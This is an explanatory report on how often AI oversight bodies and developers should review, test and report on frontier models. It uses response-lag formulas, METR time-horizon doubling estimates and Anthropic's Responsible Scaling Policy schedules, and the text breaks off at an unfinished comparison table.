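# Setting Review Cycles, Reporting Intervals and Expiry Dates for AI Oversight

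## What does it mean for oversight to keep pace?

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires the European Commission to evaluate most of its provisions every four years. The companies under the Act release new frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their time) several times a year. A developer that releases three a year will release twelve between evaluations. A few parts of the Act are reviewed more often, and a law does not need rewriting each time a product changes. But the same mismatch exists across AI oversight (the testing, reporting, rule-making and enforcement through which companies, governments and international bodies try to control AI's risks). Capabilities change within months, while the bodies that oversee them work to schedules of three months to four years or more.

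Oversight keeps pace when the rules in force still fit the systems they apply to. This depends on several timetables, which discussions of "faster oversight" often treat as one.

### Reports, reviews and expiry dates

A reporting interval is the longest time allowed between two reports that a company or oversight body must deliver. A review cycle is the fixed period after which somebody must re-examine a rule, threshold or institution. An expiry date, or sunset clause, is the date on which a rule or body ends unless somebody renews it.

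A rule with an expiry date lapses unless it is renewed, while a rule with only a review date stays in force even if the review never happens. The reason to use expiry dates is that the threat of losing the rule pushes people to reconsider it. In *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), the International Risk Governance Council's report on its London conference, the engineer Granger Morgan recommends expiry dates to force reconsideration where knowledge has gaps. His American examples are tax breaks, including those for wind and solar plants, that lapse unless legislators renew them.

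Reviews may also be scheduled for a set date or triggered by a defined event or measurement, such as a serious accident or a model crossing a capability or compute threshold. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which extra safeguards or reviews fall due, and a compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model comes under a rule. Someone has to specify in advance what counts as a trigger, and lawmakers often don't. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives the example of the EU's list of high-risk AI uses, where it is unclear what information would lead the EU to add or remove an entry. On balance, the paper favours leaving such standards open, because regulators can then respond to things nobody thought to list.

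### From a new capability to a new rule

The response lag is the time from a change in capability to when a changed rule takes effect. It has four steps: someone measures the change, someone reports it, someone with authority decides what to do, and the decision takes effect. Measuring alone can be slow because evaluators have to find or build a test that captures the new ability. One widely used measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in human expert working time) that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

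Frequent reports don't guarantee prompt action. Suppose a model released on 1 February is the first that can break into industrial control systems without human help. A monitoring body publishes its findings on the last day of every quarter.

| Step | What happens | Finished | Months since release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Evaluators build a test, run it and confirm the result | 15 March | 1.5 |
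| Report | The finding appears in the quarterly report | 31 March | 2 |
| Decide | A ministry drafts a rule, consults on it and adopts it | 30 November | 10 |
| Implement | Developers get a year to comply, then the rule binds | 30 November, next year | 22 |

By the time the rule takes effect, the monitoring body has published seven quarterly reports, all on time. If the developer releases a model every four months, it has already released five successors to the original. Monthly reporting would not have saved any time, because the finding would still have had to wait until 31 March.

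More generally, a finding that turns up at a random moment waits half a reporting interval on average, and a full interval at worst. Moving from quarterly to monthly reports therefore saves about one month on average, out of 22 in this example. The picture gets worse if the authority can reopen the rule only at a scheduled review, because then the decision has a waiting time of its own. Roughly:

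average lag = *M* + *R*/2 + *C*/2 + *D* + *I*

Here *M* is the time to measure, *R* the reporting interval, *C* the review cycle, *D* the time to decide once the review opens and *I* the time to implement. A four-year review cycle adds an average delay of two years, far more than a better reporting schedule could save. But for a developer that can change its own safeguards in a week, *C*, *D* and *I* are close to zero, and most of the delay comes from measuring and reporting. Which interval to shorten therefore depends on which term is largest for a given body.

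The drafting of the AI Act shows how oversight can lag behind technology. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) recounts that the Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their use, and that his employer, the Future of Life Institute, and others warned that August that it made no provision for general-purpose models. Duties for the developers of such models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026, five years after the warning. Nearly all of that time was spent on deciding and implementing the rules. Uuk counts the episode as a success for adaptation because negotiators redesigned the law as the technology changed. However, they were working on a text that was still open, and a change of that size to an adopted law would have to go through the legislative procedure again.

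### Too early and too late

Even a legislature that could act overnight would face the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society could change its course fairly easily, but nobody knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are plain, businesses and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct later.

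The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a problem similar to Collingridge's, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". As Xavier (2026) summarises it in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, acting too early may entrench weak or badly calibrated measures, while waiting for fuller evidence may leave societies exposed to harm. Collingridge worried that technology becomes hard to change, and the newer version adds that rules do too. An outdated rule can be too strict as easily as too lax, as Morgan's example in the IRGC report shows. Regulators once required extra metal in cast parts to allow for uncertainty about the process, and these "casting factors" are still in place even though engineers now understand casting well.

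The pacing problem is that law and institutions tend to change more slowly than the technology they govern. It is a problem of speed, whereas the Collingridge dilemma is a problem of knowledge, so solving one may do little for the other. Quicker procedures shorten the deciding and implementing steps but don't help regulators predict a new model's effects on the world. Regular review can limit the harm from mistakes made under the Collingridge dilemma, since an early rule based on thin evidence does less damage if it is soon corrected.

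The standard statement of the pacing problem comes from the legal scholar Gary Marchant, in a 2011 book he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. In the passage that IRGC reprints, he writes that the growing gap between scientific progress and the law leaves legal structures "increasingly outdated and ineffective". He gives two basic ways to close it: slow or stop scientific progress, or improve the legal system's capacity to adapt, even if that means moving beyond traditional regulation. Most of the literature on adaptive rules focuses on the second option, with little attention to the first, though Marchant's statement does not rank them.

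Thierer (2022), in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, is less worried about slow formal law. He argues that soft law, meaning informal, iterative and collaborative arrangements outside formal regulation, is already the normal way to govern fast-moving technology, and that decentralised mechanisms may suit newer concerns better than any single tool. A company can rewrite a voluntary policy in an afternoon, which helps when the policy needs tightening but also lets the company loosen it when it wants to.

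### Regulation that plans to change

Adaptive regulation includes a plan, made in advance, for gathering evidence and revising the rules. Much of the older work on it concerns air pollution, drugs and aircraft. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) sets two conditions for planned adaptation. Someone must have committed beforehand to re-evaluate an existing policy from scratch, and someone must make a systematic effort to collect new facts for that re-evaluation.

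They then searched the US federal government and found 32 initiatives for revisiting existing rules. They first excluded more than half because they could not confirm that the initiative had gone ahead and made substantive changes to rules. Six of these were official promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that agencies had kept any of them. They excluded other initiatives because agencies had changed rules without gathering fresh evidence, or had gathered evidence without changing rules, which McCray and colleagues call "learning without changing". For instance, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration produced a series of studies on how its past safety rules had worked, but the staff the researchers interviewed knew of no rule that the agency had adjusted as a result.

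Five of the 32 programmes survived the survey's screening. The Environmental Protection Agency has scheduled reviews, since it must review its air-quality standards every five years. Aviation has triggered reviews, with a standing corps of investigators ready to examine every civil accident. The other three programmes cover drug safety, human nutrition standards and animal nutrition standards. In all five, the people who assess the evidence work separately from those who decide on the rule. The survey was informal, covered only one country and may have missed some cases. Even so, five is a small number after decades of presidential orders to review old rules, which suggests that a written review clause is weak evidence that a review will happen.

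Agencies told the researchers that they plan few reviews because their budgets for writing new rules were already stretched. McCray and colleagues add that a rule is hard to enforce if it may soon be relaxed, and that reversals look like weakness. They speculate that firms would rather live with a poor rule than a changing one. Their best argument for planned reviews is that a known review date creates demand for research on whether the decision was right. Nobody has much reason to pay for such research if everyone treats the decision as permanent.

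All of these programmes need officials to act before anything changes, but some rules adjust without them. In *Instrument Choice for Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies*, Bennear and Wiener distinguish discretionary adjustment, which they call "planned", from automatic adjustment, which they call "intrinsic". Their example of the discretionary kind is the five-yearly air-quality reviews, and their example of the automatic kind is the carbon market run by a group of north-eastern US states, where a reserve releases extra emission permits once the price passes a preset level. In AI, requiring an agency to reconsider a compute threshold every year would be discretionary, and a formula that moved the threshold every year would be automatic.

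A formula can adjust a rule at once, but only in response to the quantity its drafters chose, while officials can rethink the whole rule but take years to do it. Bennear and Wiener also sketch hybrids of the two. The first question in their decision tree is whether the balance of benefits and costs is likely to change considerably. If it isn't, ordinary regulation is enough. The second is whether regulators have enough data to set thresholds now, which automatic adjustment requires, and the third concerns the politics of change. The data question is the difficult one for frontier AI, because drafters have to choose today the right quantity to track for years ahead.

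*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) also makes a formal case for adjustable limits. It models a firm developing a technology and a regulator who does not know whether that technology is beneficial or harmful. The firm is less risk-averse than the regulator, learns more along the way, and cannot undo what it has developed. The rule that gives the regulator the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm may privately learn, leaves the firm untaxed up to a hard limit. That limit loosens as the regulator grows more optimistic and tightens as it grows less so. The limit guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. When harms are rare and extreme, each uneventful step makes the firm slightly more confident, and it continues in cases where the regulator, holding the same belief, would stop.

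The model has no response lag, since the limit changes as soon as the regulator's information does. Learning in the model also depends on the level of the technology rather than the date. The model therefore supports adjustable limits, and perhaps reviews tied to technical progress, but it does not help decide whether calendar reviews should happen every six months or every two years.

The rest of this literature also offers few numbers. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends adaptive regulation as the default for emerging technologies. McCray and colleagues would reserve it for cases with major factual uncertainty or very large stakes. The disagreement hardly matters for frontier AI, which has both. *The International Risk Governance Council*, a retrospective on that body's first twenty years, notes that monitoring costs money and unstable policy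 has drawbacks of its own, so the best interval between reviews will vary from case to case. Xavier does give a figure. He proposes that public institutions review their AI governance quarterly or half-yearly, with "if-then" triggers that tighten controls between reviews, but he has not tested the scheme against a slower one.

### Who does the overseeing

Four kinds of body oversee frontier AI, and each controls different steps of the response lag. Developers' safety teams and boards can take all four steps in-house. They work under a frontier safety framework, which is the company's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. National and EU regulators test and enforce within the limits of a statute. Of these, the EU's AI Office has the most direct powers over general-purpose models in Europe; Uuk describes it as having more than 125 staff in July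 2026. Legislatures write the statute and depend on others for nearly all their measurements. International panels, such as the scientists behind the *International AI Safety Report*, assess and report but cannot change rules, so faster reports shorten the lag only where a government is ready to act on them.

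## How quickly does a review of AI capabilities go out of date?

A review's findings describe the models that existed when testing ended. Developers keep releasing new models, so the findings go out of date, and this happens sooner when capabilities grow faster. Only a few research groups have measured that growth. The best-known estimates come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that measures what frontier models can do on their own.

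### The time horizon

Ordinary test scores are hard to compare across years because models soon get nearly everything right. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring models in units of human working time instead. METR's researchers assembled tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They paid skilled professionals to do the tasks, timed them, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Then they ran AI models on each task several times and recorded how often the models succeeded.

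Models do worse on longer tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve to the decline:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time *t*. The number *α* reflects how able the model is, and *β* reflects how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the *t* at which *p* is one half. At that point the left side of the equation is zero, so the horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*). On METR's current figures, GPT-4 (2023) has a horizon of about three and a half minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) has a horizon of five hours and twenty minutes.

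The horizon describes how hard a task is for a person, not how long a model can work unattended, as people often assume. When models succeed at a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon METR then put at about two hours and seventeen minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

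Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that the trend may have sped up from 2024. METR revised the estimate in January 2026 after expanding the task set from 170 to 228, increasing the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and re-testing 14 models. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, though METR had to reuse old scores for the oldest models. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. For models released since 2024, it was 89 days.

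Part of that change came from the choice of tasks. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, making the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new set is better, but acknowledges that it has no strict rule for choosing tasks and that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice. The old estimate of 165 days had an interval of 129 to 211, which includes the new estimate of 131, so the two are compatible. A planner can use 131 days as a working figure, but it isn't precise to the day.

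### Is progress speeding up?

A review schedule based on past speed will be too slow if the speed is rising. The research institute Epoch AI tested for this in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses four metrics:

- METR's time horizon
- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score
- an index of mathematics tests
- an index based on WeirdML, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools

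Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four metrics, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. It tested each curve by fitting it to the data up to a given date and checking how well it predicted the next six months. On three of the four metrics, a single straight line from 2023 onwards did badly. The best fit was a pair of lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. The line for reasoning models rises two to three times faster. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI does not give a precise growth rate.

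Only WeirdML showed no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained their models for such tight conditions. It also notes that only about a year of data predates reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably. The other three metrics focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

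Progress can be fast even if it isn't accelerating. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts scores on the same test into horizons and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months (interval 3.8 to 5.8), close to METR's figure since 2023. It puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 38 hours, while METR's estimate for the same model was about 12. The choice of tasks seems to affect the length of the horizon much more than the speed at which it grows. This makes it easier to judge how long a review will stay current, because that depends on the speed of growth.

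All these figures depend on models that outsiders can test, and developers have newer ones in-house. A METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from mid-August to late October 2026, assessing whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

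The main measurement was Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously would have made in two. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

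The 1.9 estimate depends heavily on how METR calculates it. Other ways of analysing the scores give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests this drop may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

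Readers can't settle the matter from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its broad conclusions and describe what was missing. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the matter.

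A rival interpretation is that Anthropic made a single leap with its Mythos models and has since progressed moderately faster than before. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph this way and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that one jump with no change of pace could explain the public models alone, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) A lasting rise in speed is a reason to review more often, while a single leap is a reason to allow rules to be reopened before their next scheduled review.

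Given METR's assessment, a doubling time of 131 days may be too long for the period since late 2025. Dividing 131 days by 1.9 would not give a valid new doubling time, however, because the capabilities index and the time horizon are different scales and their baselines cover different years.

### What the measurements miss

METR's tasks have become too easy for the models. In its January revision, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. With so few long tasks, the time horizon measurements for the best models are very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

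METR's next update, on 20 November 2026, included more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. In one of these, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, add that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult.

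METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more robust to re-analysis than its estimates of the horizons themselves. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although some times come from a handful of attempts and others are guesses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included that uncertainty throughout the calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another. However, METR may have timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check. These tests also used the same set of tasks, whereas METR's January revision changed the tasks and moved the doubling time by a fifth.

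A doubling of the time horizon doesn't always mean the same amount of improvement. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI models. Difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one far more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling, so the problem affects older models most. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI has a unit that, like a degree on a thermometer, always stands for the same amount. If Lewis is right, growth in the horizon can show that a review is out of date, but not how badly.

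Success on tidy tasks may also be a poor guide to performance on messy work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also finds that the gap is widening. If so, a review of real-world usefulness goes out of date more slowly than one would expect from METR's numbers. A constant gap would not have this effect, because the same multiple would apply at both ends of the review interval. A test by Epoch AI is consistent with such a gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the institute's own work, and none reached the standard it expects of employees.

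Smooth curves also hide sudden jumps in capability. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations, citing a leap in hacking ability. Epoch AI's June 2026 article *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* confirmed a jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, though the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes a similar leap in the model's general capabilities score. It suggests that Anthropic may have trained an unusually large model, in which case progress could slow again with later models. It also suggests that Anthropic may optimise for its internal benchmarks, which would make the leap look bigger than it was.

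Above all, a time horizon does not measure risk. METR's tasks cover a narrow range of technical work, and the danger from a model also depends on its safeguards, who can use it and how well its potential victims can defend themselves. A more capable model does not always pose a high risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) rates the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models as low, while finding it plausible that they had crossed an early warning threshold. An overseer can use the horizon to see how much has changed since the last review, but someone still has to assess whether the change is dangerous.

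### How much changes between two reviews

If the time horizon doubles every *d* days, then over an interval of *I* days it grows by a factor of

2^(*I*/*d*)

(In the formula for the average lag, *I* stood for implementation time. From here on it is the interval between reviews.) The factors for three doubling times are:

| Doubling time | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
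| 7 months (Kwa and colleagues) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 116 |
| 131 days (METR, since 2023) | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6.9 | 2,300 |
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | 2.0 | 4.1 | 17 | 87,000 |

The choice of doubling time makes little difference to quarterly reviews but a large difference to annual ones. Growth over a year could be 3-fold or 17-fold depending on the doubling time used, and the uncertainty interval around the 131-day estimate alone gives a range of 4.8-fold to 10.6-fold.

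The four-year column is arithmetic, not a forecast. Claude Opus 4.5 starts at five hours and twenty minutes. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it reaches about 600 hours, or 15 working weeks, after four years. Doubling every 131 days gives about 12,000 hours, or six working years. Doubling every 89 days gives more than 200 working years, far beyond anything METR could test. Nobody knows which of these rates is closest, so an overseer who fixes a four-year cycle today is committing to rules for systems that nobody can yet describe.

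Reliability changes as well. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) reports that the 80% horizon trails the 50% horizon by about two doublings. If horizons double every seven months, models will take about 14 months to go from completing a task 50% of the time to completing it 80% of the time. If they double every 131 days, it will take under nine months. So a reviewer who decides that an ability is too unreliable to worry about may be wrong before the next annual review.

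Cotra's article describes a careful forecast that was meant to last a year but needed revising after seven weeks. On 14 January 2026, when the leading model had a time horizon of about five hours, Cotra predicted that the best model at the end of the year would reach about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40. By 5 March METR had measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, though the measurement was noisy and had a wide interval. Cotra, who had since joined METR, wrote that the forecast already seemed much too conservative.

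METR also needs at least one to two weeks for one evaluation, and it skips some models for lack of staff. It added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, which Nguyen and Fithian treat as the last point before the chart ended. About six months passed before the November update, long enough for the horizon to grow 2.6 times if it doubles every 131 days.

The same calculation can also be reversed to estimate how long models will take to reach a level that would call for stricter rules. If the best model is a factor *g* short of that level, the time is *d* log₂(*g*), where *d* is the doubling time. A factor of four is two doublings, which take 14 months at the slower rate and less than nine at the faster one. The review interval and the response lag must together fit within that time. If changing the rules takes six months, an overseer who expects a doubling every 131 days has to review again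 within about two and a half months.

If the lag is longer, no review interval is short enough to make up for it. In the earlier example of a model that could break into industrial control systems, the new rule came 22 months after the model's release. In that time, the horizon would grow about 9-fold if it doubled every seven months and 35-fold if it doubled every 131 days.

### How often is it worth reviewing?

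The discussion so far has treated shorter intervals as better, but reviews require money and staff time. A simple model with invented figures illustrates the trade-off.

Let each review cost *c*. With one review every *I* years, the yearly bill is *c*/*I*. Between reviews the rule gets older and fits the technology less well. Suppose the harm from this rises steadily, by *h* for every year of the rule's age. Just after an update the rule is fresh and just before the next it is *I* years old, so its average age is *I*/2. Any decision also takes time to bind. If that lag is *L*, the rule in force is always *L* years older than it would otherwise be. (*L* leaves out the wait for the next review, which *I*/2 already covers.) The total cost per year is then

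*c*/*I* + *h*(*I*/2 + *L*)

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. To find the cheapest interval, set the derivative with respect to *I* to zero. That gives −*c*/*I*² + *h*/2 = 0, and so

*I*\* = √(2*c*/*h*)

Companies use the same square-root rule to decide how often to reorder stock.

Take a review that costs $0.5 million and harm that rises by $4 million a year for each year of the rule's age. A rule that is one year out of date then does harm at a rate of $4 million a year, and one that is two years out of date does $8 million. The best interval is √(2 × 0.5/4) = 0.5 years, or six months. If *h* doubles to $8 million, it falls to about 4.2 months. With *h* back at $4 million and a lag of one year, the yearly costs in millions of dollars are:

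| Interval | Reviews | Waiting for the next review | Lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| 6 months | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 12 months | 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| 4 years | 0.1 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 12.1 |

At the best interval, the lag accounts for two-thirds of the cost. Moving from yearly to half-yearly reviews would save $0.5 million a year, as would cutting the lag by six weeks. The lag does not appear in the formula for *I*\*, so under this model a slow legislature should review as often as a quick one, though it would gain more from speeding up its decisions.

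The total cost is also fairly flat around the best interval. Reviewing twice or half as often as is ideal adds only 8% here. An overseer who can't decide between three months and twelve could pick six, which would add little to the cost whichever of the two was ideal. A four-year cycle, however, doubles the total cost.

Because of the square root, disputes about the speed of progress affect the interval less than proportionally. If harm rises in proportion to the number of doublings since the last review, going from a doubling every seven months to one every 131 days raises *h* by a factor of 1.6 and shortens a six-month interval to 4.7 months. METR's range for Anthropic's speed-up, 1.1 to 2.9, would shorten six months to between 5.7 and 3.5 months. All of these intervals are a few months long, so an overseer needn't wait for researchers to agree on how fast progress is.

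### Where the model fails

Harm may not rise in a straight line. Suppose it grows with the time horizon, starting at the same rate and following the 131-day trend. Without the lag, the best interval shortens only from six months to about four and a half, but the cost of a four-year cycle rises from $8 million a year to about $600 million. The lag now affects the best interval too, because each month of waiting adds more harm than the one before. With a one-year lag, the best interval is about two months. The lag can therefore be left out of the choice of interval only if harm rises steadily, which nobody has shown.

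The model also fails when capabilities jump suddenly. If the time horizon made eight months of progress in two, as the general capabilities score may have done with Mythos Preview, it would grow about 3.6 times in those two months, which is more than a half-yearly schedule allows for between reviews. On average, the next review would come three months after such a jump, and halving the interval would bring it forward by only six weeks. Shortening the interval is an inefficient way to catch rare events, because the overseer must also carry out every review in which nothing has happened.

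The model adds up monetary costs and assumes that a later review can put things right at a price. That is reasonable for a reporting form that collects the wrong data, but it makes little sense for irreversible harm, such as the release of a pathogen or the theft of model weights. The average cost is a poor guide to such harm, and an overseer would do better to work from the margin *g* and keep the interval and the lag together shorter than the time AI models need to reach the dangerous level. If even the shortest practical interval is too long, the remaining options are to cut the lag or to hold development below that level until the rules are ready, as Koh and Sanguanmoo's hard limit on development does.

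Finally, the cost of a review may rise. Four people attempting a 40-hour task need 160 hours in total before any model is tested on it, and longer horizons call for longer tasks. If *c* grew as fast as the horizon does at the 131-day rate, it would be 6.9 times higher after a year, and *I*\* would stretch from six months to nearly sixteen. Anthropic has lengthened its testing interval once, from three months to six. Under the formula, that would be efficient if testing had become more expensive and nothing else had changed. But *h* is also likely to rise as models become more capable, and it is harder to estimate than *c*, because an agency can get *c* from its accounts but may learn *h* only after a rule has failed.

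## How often do AI developers re-test and report?

Anthropic's move from testing every three months to every six is unusually well documented, because the company keeps a public record of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy. It published the policy, the first frontier safety framework from any developer, in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. The record shows how the company fared under a strict testing schedule it had set for itself.

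### From three months to six

The 2023 version tied re-testing to growth in effective compute, meaning training computation adjusted for better algorithms. A developer that triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its training increases effective compute ninefold. The policy also required Anthropic to re-test every three months, even without a big new training run, because engineers can make an existing model more capable with better tools or extra fine-tuning.

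Anthropic also wanted a safety margin, so its tests were meant to trigger a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. Tests were due at every fourfold increase in effective compute, so a model that passed should not have reached that level before the next test.

Anthropic (2026) lists on its policy updates page where it fell short in the first year. One round of tests finished three days after the three-month limit, and the teams used the extra days to get better performance out of the models. Some tests left out basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. In one risk area, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin.

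The October 2024 version kept a compute trigger, set at a fourfold increase, and extended the time limit from three months to six. Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the three-month limit had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. It also dropped the sixfold margin because it did not think the science could support a precise figure.

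A three-day delay is a poor reason to double the testing interval. The missing techniques are a better reason, since a weak test makes a model look less capable than it is. But with the longer interval, a new ability can go untested for up to three months longer, and six weeks longer on average. Anthropic's notes do not include an estimate of how much the extra time improved accuracy, so outsiders can't judge whether the improvement justified the longer wait.

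OpenAI says in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major training run. It therefore built automated tests that can keep up, and it continues to run slower, expert-led "deep dives" to check that the automated tests measure the right things. A developer that splits its testing this way can set a shorter interval for the automated tests than for the deep dives.

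Unlike a fixed date, Anthropic's compute trigger could make testing more frequent as AI progress sped up, without anyone having to rewrite the rule. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in an example in Anthropic's policy, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit comes first. If progress doubles in speed, to 81-fold a year, a fourfold increase takes under four months and the compute trigger comes first.

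### How Anthropic reports now

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The current version, in force since 8 July, sets an interval for reports but no longer for tests. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with test results for each model the report covers, a description of the safeguards, and the company's reasons for thinking the benefits justify the risks. Risk Reports do not come out with each new model, since releases have their own technical document, called a system card.

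The process works as follows:

1. Anthropic picks a coverage date, at most 30 days before publication. The report covers every model on public release at that date, plus any internal model that Anthropic thinks could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports.
2. Staff experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve it and send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. If the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other developers' models, the board and the Trust must approve the report as well.
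3. If an outside review is due, Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust. It asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.
4. Anthropic publishes a version of the report that discloses where it has removed material.

Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. If it decides that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks, it must publish the analysis within 30 days. About once a year, it must have a third party check whether it has followed its main procedures, though not whether its judgements about risk were right.

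Under these rules, the latest report can be up to seven months out of date, because six months can pass between reports and each report's coverage date can be a month before its publication. At the 131-day rate, the time horizon grows about threefold in seven months. Anthropic says it added the 30-day allowance in July so that its staff would not have to incorporate very recent changes at short notice.

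The separate analyses should catch the biggest jumps in capability, but Anthropic decides what counts as "significantly more capable". The 2024 version set this at a fourfold increase in effective compute. The 30 days for an internal model also start only when Anthropic reaches its conclusion, which may be long after staff began using the model.

Anthropic's policy requires outside review only if a report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and is too heavily redacted for outsiders to judge its conclusions. The Trust can also request a review. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews done before the board sees the report, but reviewers may finish afterward.

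### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI tests its models under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), but its clearest reporting deadlines are in its newer *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI published the newer framework in May 2026 to show how it meets its legal duties in California and the EU. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies mainly on tests before release and on triggers.

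| Developer | At release | Trigger between releases | Calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
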